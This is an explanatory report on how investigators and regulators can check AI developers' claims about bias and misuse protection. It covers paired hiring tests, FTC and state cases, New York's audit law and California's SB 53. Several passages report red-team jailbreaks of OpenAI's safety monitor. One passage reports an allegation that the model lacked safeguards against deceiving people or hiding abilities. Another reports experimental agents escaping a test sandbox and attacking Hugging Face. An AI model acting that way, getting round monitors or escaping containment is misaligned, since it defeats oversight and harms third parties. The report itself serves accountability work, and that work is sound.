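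In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks got nearly the opposite result from chat models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They found little bias when they used a bare prompt with an instruction not to discriminate. They then added details that a real recruiter's software might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to be highly selective. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

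Developers have since released newer models, so these figures don't apply to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. The effect of context probably matters more to an investigator than the exact gaps. She could run a perfect paired test in an empty chat window and still clear a product that discriminates once an employer has set it up. She should also check for a preference in either direction, because US law protects white and male applicants too.

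### The four-fifths ratio and other measures

US agencies that enforce employment law have long used a simpler measure, the impact ratio, which compares the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb".

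The ratio and McNemar's test can give different results. The hiring assistant above has a ratio of 36/40, or 0.90, which passes, although McNemar's test found a preference. A small employer can also fail by chance. If it selects 6 of 20 women and 8 of 20 men, the ratio is 0.75, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.875, which would pass. The ratio is also a poor guide when nearly all outcomes are favorable. If a chatbot answers 99% of harmless medical questions from one group and 98% from another, the ratio is 0.99, but the second group is refused twice as often.

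A deeper disagreement arises when the groups differ in something the tool is supposed to measure. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for a job, and 500 are qualified in group A and 250 in group B. The tool sorts the applicants as follows.

| Question | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What share of applicants does it select? | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | No, the ratio is 0.5 |
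| What share of qualified applicants does it select? | 400 of 500 (80%) | 200 of 250 (80%) | Yes |
| What share of those it selects are qualified? | 400 of 500 (80%) | 200 of 250 (80%) | Yes |
| What share of unqualified applicants does it select? | 100 of 500 (20%) | 50 of 750 (6.7%) | No |

If the tool also ignores names, it will pass a paired test. The developer could advertise equal treatment of qualified applicants, and a critic could report that group B gets half as many offers, and both would be right. Better engineering won't fully remove the conflict. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the quantities in the table are tied together:

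false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × s

Here p is the share of the group that is qualified, v is the share of selected applicants who are qualified, and s is the share of qualified applicants the tool selects. If p differs between groups but v and s do not, the false positive rate must also differ, unless the tool produces no false positives or selects no qualified applicants.

Everything in the table also depends on who decided which applicants were "qualified". If those judgments come from past managers' ratings, and the managers were prejudiced, a tool can score well on the middle two rows by copying their ratings.

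### IntelliVision's claim of zero bias

A company that advertises an "unbiased" product has therefore made several claims at once. In December 2024, the FTC announced a complaint against IntelliVision, which sold facial-recognition software for home security systems and other products and advertised it as having "zero gender or racial bias". The natural measure for checking that claim is the error rate for each group. A paired test would have been little use, since nobody can change the race of a face and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged.

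The standards agency NIST had published error rates for algorithms that IntelliVision submitted to its testing programme. According to the FTC, these rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. IntelliVision had also advertised that it trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC said it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variations of them. As with Workado, the FTC could compare an advertisement with someone else's figures without testing the product.

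Ferguson supported the case but did not accept that unequal error rates are necessarily bias. In a separate statement, he reasoned that "bias" has more than one meaning and that IntelliVision had not told customers which it intended, so the company had to be able to support every reasonable reading. This standard seems right, but it is demanding. In the hiring example, a developer that promised "no bias" would have to support that claim for all four rows of the table, which it could not do.

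The FTC made its order against IntelliVision final in January 2025. The company paid nothing, but it may not misrepresent how accurate its software is or how it performs for people of different sexes, ethnicities and skin tones. It needs competent and reliable testing before it makes such claims, and it must document the tests, including the number and source of the images, how many different people they show, and any demographic information it collected about them.

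### Earnest's untested lending models

In July 2025 Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company that used AI models to decide who got loans and on what terms. The company's conduct mattered more in this case than its advertising.

The state alleged that Earnest's models used the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The rate does not refer to race, but racial groups are not spread evenly across colleges. Earnest also had a rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. The state further alleged that Earnest had trained a model on its staff's discretionary decisions and had not tested its models for unequal effects.

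A name-swapping test could have missed the college problem, because two applicants from the same college would get the same penalty whatever their names, and the investigator would record a match. To find the effect, she would need approval rates by group for real applicants, or a second set of pairs that changed the college and held everything else constant. Lenders often don't record race, so a regulator may have to estimate it from surnames and addresses, which adds another source of error.

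The company did not admit wrongdoing. It agreed to stop the practices at issue, adopt written rules for its AI models, give a team responsibility for them, test regularly for unfair effects and report to the attorney general. Unlike the FTC's order against IntelliVision, the settlement requires testing even if the company advertises nothing about fairness.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City goes further by making employers publish test results. Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions about hiring and promotion. An employer using such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The audit reports selection or scoring rates by sex,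 race and ethnicity, along with impact ratios. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can lawfully publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. "Independently audited for bias" therefore means only that an independent auditor calculated the ratio. The calculation can also leave out applicants whose race is unknown. Suppose an audit covers 1,000 applicants from group A, of whom the tool selected 400, and 500 from group B, of whom it selected 170. The ratio is 0.85. A footnote mentions another 300 applicants who did not state their race, 60 of whom the tool selected. If 200 of them belonged to group B and the tool selected only 20 of those, the true ratio is about 0.68. Gerchick and colleagues found that tools could often be in violation of the four-fifths rule once they accounted for such missing data.

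The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which also polices subscriptions, hidden fees and misleading shops, enforces the law. That makes the law probably the best real-world test of how a generalist agency oversees bias audits. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller concluded that DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 was ineffective. DCWP had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

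The 17 are only potential violations, since nobody has fully investigated them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that they concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Judging some of these requires statistical knowledge, but a paralegal can check whether a company posted its results. According to the Comptroller, DCWP neither used its formal workbook for such reviews nor consulted the city's technology office, though it could have done both. The failure owes more to DCWP not using these resources than to a lack of expertise.

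Its other source of leads was complaints, but it received few. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a perfect hotline might not have helped much, because rejected applicants usually can't tell that software was involved, let alone that it was biased.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations on its own initiative. Those refusals weaken its point about non-compliance, since an agency that relies on rare complaints won't see much of it.

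All 32 companies had published audits, but most employers had not. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. More than a year after the law took effect, Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported around 25 companies with audits and no enforcement actions. Gerchick and colleagues searched for about 18 months and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants.

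These figures don't show that the rest broke the law. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences decisions enough for the law to cover it, and an outsider can't tell an employer that owes an audit from one that doesn't. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Employers' discretion also makes the published results look better than they should. In the audits Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8, but an employer with a low ratio has good reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

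DCWP has changed since the Comptroller's review. Sam Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer-protection bureau under President Biden, has been its commissioner for most of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. DCWP could now repeat the review of 32 companies to see whether it finds what the Comptroller found.

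### The FTC's proposal on steering

New York and Massachusetts want companies to look for unequal results, and a company that finds them will often adjust its model. Under the policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026, that adjustment could itself deceive consumers. President Trump had ordered the agency, in Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, to write a statement explaining how the federal ban on deception applies to state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models".

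The FTC argues that AI companies have told the public, openly or by implication, that their systems "aim to produce the best output possible" within technical and financial limits. Consumers therefore expect a system to pursue the goal they give it. On this reasoning, a company that deliberately steers outputs towards another goal without disclosing it has probably misled consumers, whatever its motive. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* quotes the FTC's example of a model secretly trained to correct what its developer considers "historical injustices" in the facts.

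Under this theory, complying with state law does not excuse a company. The FTC cited Colorado's AI Act, which it said pushed companies to avoid outputs that could lead to unequal results for different groups, and argued that federal law overrides such a statute where the two conflict. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had already repealed the rules in question. A company can avoid liability by disclosing the other goal, but only if the disclosure is prominent enough to change what customers expect.

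Part of this is defensible. A lender that buys a tool to predict defaults would want to know if the vendor had tuned it to predict something else. People also rely heavily on AI answers, and the FTC cites a developer's finding that users accept them unchecked more than 90% of the time. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), written for the think tank TechFreedom, agrees that hidden design goals can be a consumer-protection problem and that a company's motive doesn't matter.

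But Sayyed thinks the FTC has skipped the proof its own rules require. It inferred a single promise by the whole industry from slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", which he considers puffery, and offered no surveys of what consumers understood. The 90% figure shows that people rely on the answers, but not what they believe about how companies train the models. The FTC cited only a single news story about one employee's remarks as evidence that companies secretly distort facts.

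He also objects that the proposal is one-sided. A footnote exempts safety refusals and limits imposed for cybersecurity, while the examples of deception concern equity and "left-wing ideology". An undisclosed refusal also overrides the user's goal. The exemption helps developers of safeguards against self-harm and malware, but the FTC doesn't base it on any finding about what consumers expect.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argue that there is no unaltered, accurate version of a model for a developer to depart from, and that the First Amendment bars the government from deciding which version is right. After its first training on text, a model is barely usable, and every later step that makes it useful involves choices about which answers are better. The groups accept that individual facts can still be wrong, so their objection is strongest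 for advice and opinions and weaker for a tool that predicts loan defaults.

The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the assumption that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. The center is plainly right about problems like IntelliVision's, because software that makes fewer mistakes on women's faces is more accurate. The hiring table shows a harder case. To raise the ratio from 0.5 to 0.8 without changing group A's results, the tool would have to select 400 people from group B, where only 250 are qualified. That adjustment reduces accuracy if "qualified" is a fair label, but it may not if the label reflects old prejudice.

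The comment period closed on July 31. On August 19, DiResta still described the statement as proposed, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Even a final version would not bind courts. The agency would have to prove deception case by case, and judges would decide whether federal law preempts state laws.

Developers who advertise bias mitigation would be wise to prepare for investigators to check their claims, and the safest wording is probably also the easiest to check. For example, "We train our model so that changing an applicant's name does not change its hiring advice" discloses a design goal, as the FTC wants, and an investigator can test it with 500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the applicant's name. A developer that promises "objective answers" on its home page and describes its fairness adjustments only deep in a system card would be at greater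 legal risk. If it dropped the adjustments, a state attorney general might ask it the same questions that Massachusetts asked Earnest.

The FTC would also have trouble proving a steering case from outside the company, because its theory covers only deliberate design choices and a paired test can't show what a developer intended. The agency would need the training instructions, the criteria used to reward the model's answers, and the emails of the people who wrote them.

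## Checking claims about protection against misuse

An investigator can test a hiring assistant for bias by comparing its results on 500 pairs of applications, but she has no similarly simple test for a claim such as "strong protections against biological or cyber misuse". She would need to know which answers would help an attacker, obtain them without creating a danger herself, and keep trying for as long as a determined criminal would. Even then, she would have tested only the protections that a user can see.

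### Why an ordinary test falls short

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards on a coding model released on February 5. Misuse is hard to identify largely because cybersecurity knowledge is "dual use", meaning that attackers and defenders both need it. A request to find a flaw in a program may come from a thief or from the program's author. OpenAI therefore sorts requests into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions, but a lawyer could not tell from a page of code which category applies. OpenAI had cybersecurity experts label its hardest test examples, and it concedes that experts may disagree about borderline cases.

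Software does not remove the need for experts. On those hard examples, OpenAI's automated monitor caught 88.8% of the model's risky answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were risky. An agency that bought its own AI grader would probably also find that most flagged answers were not risky.

Claims about protection against biological misuse are especially hard to check. If the safeguard fails during a test, the investigator's office laptop may then contain instructions for a weapon, and nobody can safely confirm that they work. The agency could hardly attach the transcript to a public complaint either. Investigators can test cyberattacks on an isolated network, but trying one on someone else's computers without permission is generally a crime.

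Much of the protection also works where users can't see it. OpenAI's monitor reads prompts and answers, sends some risky traffic to a less capable model, and adds to a record of strikes against the account. People who often ask for high-risk help must verify their identity to keep getting it. If the investigator obtains a harmful answer on Monday and OpenAI bans her account on Tuesday, the protection failed against an attacker who needed one answer but may have worked against one who needed a month of help. OpenAI argues that the most serious attacks are long campaigns and that single actions are a poor measure of the risk. This is reasonable, but it means a single transcript will rarely refute the company's claim.

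### How hard the attacker tries

The result of a misuse test depends heavily on the tester's skill and patience. OpenAI reports that testers spent 1,375 hours looking for "universal" jailbreaks, which in this exercise had to defeat the monitor on all six sample requests. They found six such jailbreaks, or about one every 229 hours, and another 14 that worked on at least four of the requests. In a separate 2,151-hour exercise, testers found 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. OpenAI concluded that the monitor needed more work but that getting past it took "a high level of effort".

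The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, the jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of the requests OpenAI supplied. Most attempts may still have failed. If all the requests were equally hard, a success rate of 0.75% per attempt would produce that result, since 1 − 0.9925^200 ≈ 0.78. If an investigator then tried the institute's method five times on one request, all five attempts would fail about 96% of the time, and the investigator might well report that the safeguard held.

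The ten-hour and 229-hour figures measure slightly different things. The institute's test, as OpenAI describes it, covered the model and its monitor but not account bans, and account monitoring should detect someone who sends a dangerous request 200 times. OpenAI also observed that its more skilled testers broke through faster, while less skilled groups reported no universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's statement that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models is "extremely difficult" could therefore be true for most criminals but not for a skilled team.

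### What government testers have published

The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), employ the specialists that consumer agencies lack. Both had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's account of CAISI's work focuses more on what the model could do than on what its safeguards stopped. CAISI used the model to find previously unknown bugs in real software, and the model was still making progress after tens of hours.

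In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models CAISI tested alongside it. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

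A finding like the one on DeepSeek could be useful to an enforcer because it names the model and gives a rate. A lawyer could compare it with an advertisement, as the FTC did with another government laboratory's figures in the IntelliVision case. DeepSeek's expert would ask for the prompts and point out that CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American technology. The British comparison does not name the two models, so an enforcer could use it to show that safeguards in general can break, but not to support a case against a particular developer.

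The ten-hour jailbreak falls in between. OpenAI's card describes it in only a few sentences and omits the requests and the scoring rules, so an agency would need records or a witness from the institute to prove the details. The institute might be reluctant to provide them, since it depends on developers for early access. But OpenAI itself published the result on the day it released the model. If a developer did that and then advertised its safeguards as unbreakable, an agency could quote the published document to show what the developer knew.

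### The bullying that NGL's filter let through

Enforcers have also challenged claims about misuse protection without using specialists. The makers of NGL, an app through which teenagers received anonymous messages, called it a "safe space for teens" and promised that "world class AI content moderation" would filter out bullying.

The FTC (2024) and the Los Angeles District Attorney's Office relied on tests by journalists in their July 2024 complaint against NGL. One news outlet found that NGL's filter allowed "You're fat", "You're ugly" and "Everyone hates you". Another got threatening messages with knife emojis through, although NGL advertised that the filter could interpret emojis. An assistant principal in New York had told the company that students were using the app to send threats and sexually explicit content, and hundreds of parents, children and teenagers had complained of harm.

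A few insults aren't enough to measure the filter's failure rate, but a bullying filter that lets through "You're ugly" fails at its most ordinary task, and any adult can judge that message. The user complaints are weaker evidence about the filter than they seem, because NGL was sending users fake messages to keep them interested, and one founder wrote that many of the "harassment" complaints came from those. The complaints are better evidence of what the company knew. Its staff had also read several of the press reports, and the company kept making the claim.

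NGL and two founders agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to minors. According to the FTC, the order also bars them from misrepresenting what any AI system can filter. The case also covered deceptive billing and children's privacy, so the payment is a poor guide to the penalty for a false filter claim alone. The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office noted that the company did not admit wrongdoing. The FTC (2024) advised other businesses that AI claims "aren't puffery" and need proof like any other objective claim.

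### Aylo's promises and its review queue

A lawyer can't check safeguards against biological misuse by typing in a prompt and judging the answer, as they could with an insult like "You're ugly." The case against Aylo, which runs Pornhub and more than 100 other pornographic sites, is a better example to follow for such claims because it depended on what the company's staff did. Aylo had said for years that it worked to keep out child sexual abuse material and videos of people who had not consented. In September 2025 the FTC (2025) and the state of Utah compared those promises with the company's policies, emails and employees' sworn testimony.

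| What Aylo promised | What the agencies alleged | Records that bear on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff promptly review videos that users flag | Until May 2020, staff reviewed a video only after more than 15 flags; over 700,000 flagged videos had built up | The written policy and the review queue |
| It bans people who upload child abuse material | Until June 2021, a ban on one site did not apply to the others; at least 20 people banned elsewhere were active on Pornhub | Ban lists from each site |
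| Digital fingerprints stop removed videos from returning | Hundreds returned between 2017 and 2021 | Removal logs and emails to the software vendor |
| People review every upload | Until April 2020, nobody had reviewed the 5 million videos on four sister sites | Moderators' logs |

Some of the most damaging evidence came from simple division. In 2019 the average moderator reviewed 750 videos and 1,400 photo albums in an eight-hour shift. Even with no time spent on the albums, that left less than 40 seconds per video, and about a tenth of that year's Pornhub uploads ran for more than half an hour. Aylo also told moderators to remove no more than 0.6% of uploads on one site and 0.4% on another, whatever the videos showed.

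The date of a claim also mattered. In August 2020, Aylo told a bank handling its card payments that it reviewed all flagged content within 24 hours. At the time, more than 600,000 flagged videos were awaiting review.

Aylo settled, and the FTC announced a $15 million penalty, $5 million of which the company must pay to Utah. The order replaces vague promises with duties that an agency can check. Perkins Coie explains that any human moderators must be fluent in a video's language and watch and listen to all of it before it goes live, or read a full translated transcript. But the method is slow. The FTC took testimony in 2023, largely about events of 2020 and earlier, and sued two years later. An AI developer might replace its model several times in that period.

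### Asking an AI developer for the same records

Claims about protection against AI misuse also include promises about what people and systems will do. An agency can start with a simple online check of whether the company published a promised report on time.

A lawyer can next check whether the company took the steps it said it would take before release. In the GPT-5.3-Codex exercises, testers attacked OpenAI's monitor while it was attached to earlier models, the last of which was GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI expects that the newer model would not change the results much, and the lawyer can ask what supports that view. She can also demand the internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI's advisory group relied on when it judged the protections sufficient, and check whether it predates the launch.

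She should then ask whether the safeguard ran on every product. OpenAI planned to let companies that build on its API attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, so that it could act against one person without punishing a whole business. The card says customers "can" include it. If many do not, a promise to stop individual abusers holds in OpenAI's own app but is weaker elsewhere. OpenAI should be able to tell her what share of API traffic carries an identifier.

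Speed is the easiest to measure. The agency can ask for the time between each flag and a decision, the number of cases waiting, and the number of banned users who came back. OpenAI's list of remaining risks includes false alarms that delay the detection of real attackers, and banned people who return under new identities.

Good records would not prove the protection is strong, because a company could review every flag within an hour and still miss the conversations its monitor never flagged, like the 132 that OpenAI's testers found.

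### Frameworks that an attorney general can enforce

Ordinary consumer law is hard to apply to misuse claims because the people at risk are rarely the developer's customers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) largely avoids this problem. Since January 1, 2026, its main duties have applied to developers that build the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), they must also publish the results of those assessments, the involvement of any outside evaluators and the steps they took under the framework. They can publish this information in a system card.

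California's law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. Under the penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15*, failing to follow the framework, publish a required document or report an incident is itself a violation. Unlike the FTC, the state does not have to show that a statement deceived consumers if it can show that the company skipped a step written in its framework. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

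The law has three important limits:

- It covers only catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins summarises this as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without human oversight. Claims about self-harm, harassment or everyday fraud remain under ordinary consumer law.
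- A false statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, an exception that appears in the text from Counsel Stack. The FTC's deception standard has no such exception.
- Incident reports go to the state, not the public, usually within 15 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty did not cover OpenAI's models when they escaped from a safety test in July 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

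OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August it asked California to go further and require monitoring of models during development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It uses California's revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that lawmakers cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, the attorney general can sue over false statements and missing reports, but private citizens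 cannot. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write rules and, according to Davis Polk, enforce some provisions itself. If that office hires well, New York's attorney general could have specialists to consult, which SB 53 does not provide for California's attorney general.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Neither law specifies how strong a safeguard must be. Each developer writes its own framework, so a case may depend on how clear that framework is. The first public allegation under SB 53, made less than six weeks after the law took effect, concerned the meaning of a few words.

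OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that under the framework this rating also required safeguards against the model itself deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. The allegation concerned the model's own misbehaviour, particularly inside OpenAI, and the monitoring and access controls aimed at criminals were in place.

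OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. After reading the documents, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

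OpenAI monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact, and it wrote in its own card that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal risks. That largely settles whether adequate safeguards existed, but not whether the framework required more. It is suspicious when a company discovers an ambiguity at launch and resolves it in its own favour, though older emails might show that its staff had always read the rule that way.

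If OpenAI's reading is right, the case depends on how autonomous the model was, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test of autonomy and relied on substitutes and expert judgement. Its card says that the cybersecurity results suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy", and CAISI's long sessions support this. But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. An attorney general would need an expert to assess this evidence.

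SB 53's good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's statements that it had complied. The exception's wording covers only statements, so it would not obviously excuse a failure to follow the framework. No court seems to have ruled on this. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No public action on the allegation appears to have followed, although California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack.

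That attack, in which the models reportedly worked on their own for days, revived the argument. Nolan (2026) reported in July that Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, had asked where the safeguards were now. The attack is weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI identified newer models as the attackers. Several experts also thought those newer models had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston agreed on a plain reading of the definition, but conceded that its reference to exploits "of all severity levels" left room for dispute.

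Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI more practical questions in a follow-up to his August 10 letter. He asked how the company had classified the models, at what level, on what date and by whom, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the evaluation began. A lawyer with no technical training could ask the same questions about GPT-5.3-Codex and check the answers against dated documents.

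## Comparing public statements with internal records

Only OpenAI's own records can show when it classified a model, who approved the release and what they knew at the time. Most claims about a company's processes can likewise be checked only against its internal records. Agencies do this by comparing what the company told the public with what its staff wrote internally, as the FTC and Utah did with Aylo. California is now trying to do the same with OpenAI, but says the company has withheld most of the records the state demanded.

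### How to make the comparison

Suppose the developer of the fictional teen chatbot also says "We test every model before release." The investigator first collects what the company has said about pre-release testing in web pages, app-store listings, system cards, social media posts, interviews, letters to legislators and sales material for schools. For each statement, she notes the exact words, when they appeared, when they changed and who was likely to read them.

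Next, the investigator works out which records should exist if the statement is true, and asks for those. A demand for "all documents about safety" is likely to lead to a long argument over cost, and even if she wins, she may receive a million pages.

| Public statement | Records to demand | Whom to interview | Mismatch to look for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Refuses requests for self-harm instructions" | Test results for the product on sale; complaints about self-harm answers | The engineer who ran the tests | Staff knew of frequent failures while the page was up |
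| "We test every model before release" | A list of releases, with a dated test report and approval for each | Whoever approved the launches | A model went on sale before its report was finished |
| "We monitor for misuse around the clock" | Alert logs, staff rotas, time from alert to review | The people on night shifts | Alerts sat unread until morning |
| "We are open about serious incidents" | The internal incident log and its definitions | Whoever keeps the log | Serious incidents never reached the public list |

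Interviews matter because a document can suggest a more thorough review than took place. A ticked box marked "safety review complete" might represent three weeks of testing or a single email. The investigator should separately interview the engineer who ran the tests and the manager who approved the launch, and ask each what would have stopped the release.

Finally, the investigator puts the public statements and internal records in date order. Suppose the developer published a claim about its model's self-harm safeguards on March 1, an internal test on March 10 found that refusals failed in a fifth of long conversations, and the claim stayed up until June. The investigator would ask what evidence the company had for the claim before March 10, and why it kept publishing the claim after its own test contradicted it.

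The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive. But to get consumers refunds through its slow two-stage route, it must show in the second stage that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. An email dated March 11 would help considerably to show this.

### Powers to demand records

In consumer-protection cases, the FTC usually gets records through a civil investigative demand. The Commission votes on a resolution describing the subject of the investigation, and a commissioner then signs each demand. The company must discuss its objections with FTC staff and generally has 20 days to ask the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand.

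If the company still refuses to hand over the records, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand, and the company faces no penalty until it disobeys the judge. Since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), judges have mainly asked whether the agency has authority over the subject, whether the demand is definite enough and whether the records are reasonably relevant. An agency will therefore usually win, but the case may take months.

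Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the agency order companies to answer written questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test for and monitor harm to children. Asking every company the same questions can reveal that one tests much less than its rivals. But 6(b) studies are slow. The FTC sent orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

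State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer laws. California calls its version an investigative subpoena, and a company that ignores one can likewise be taken to court.

Texas has added a power specific to AI. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect in January 2026, and only the attorney general can enforce it. After a complaint through the state's online form, he can demand a high-level description of a system's purpose, inputs, outputs, safeguards and monitoring after release. He can also demand the type of training data, any metrics the company uses to evaluate performance, any known limitations, and other documents reasonably necessary for the investigation. The metrics and known limitations are the most useful for checking a public claim, because they can show whether the company has privately recorded failures in a safeguard it advertises.

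The Texas law is narrower than that list suggests. The complaint must allege a violation of the law itself, which bans, for example, developing AI with the intention of encouraging suicide or crime, or of discriminating unlawfully. It has no general ban on false statements about safeguards. The company also gets 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue, and it has a defence if it found the problem through its own adversarial testing. For a false advertisement, Texas would do better to use its older consumer-protection statute, which it used against Pieces and which also lets it demand documents.

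Agencies can also ask developers for information by letter. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's release *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states had jointly demanded information from the company after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A letter has less force than a subpoena, but any answer gives agencies another dated statement to check. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the FTC was also looking into OpenAI and other developers.

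### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026. The California Attorney General's Office served a subpoena on September 30 and announced it the next day in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Bonta sued 47 days after the subpoena was served, on November 16.

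The two sides agree on the outline of the attack. In July, experimental OpenAI models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, in a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. They got out and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) quotes the complaint's count of roughly 17,600 hostile actions by about 700 agents. The evaluation group METR has also investigated the attack.

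The dispute is over what OpenAI had told the public about such tests. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office argues that the company's assurances were misleading. The right-hand column below also draws on Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) and Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

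| OpenAI's assurance, as the state describes it | What the state alleges | What OpenAI has reportedly acknowledged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It tested models in environments secure enough to hold them | The environment was "flawed and exploitable", and OpenAI knew the models were dangerous | In an August report, it said models had bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet |
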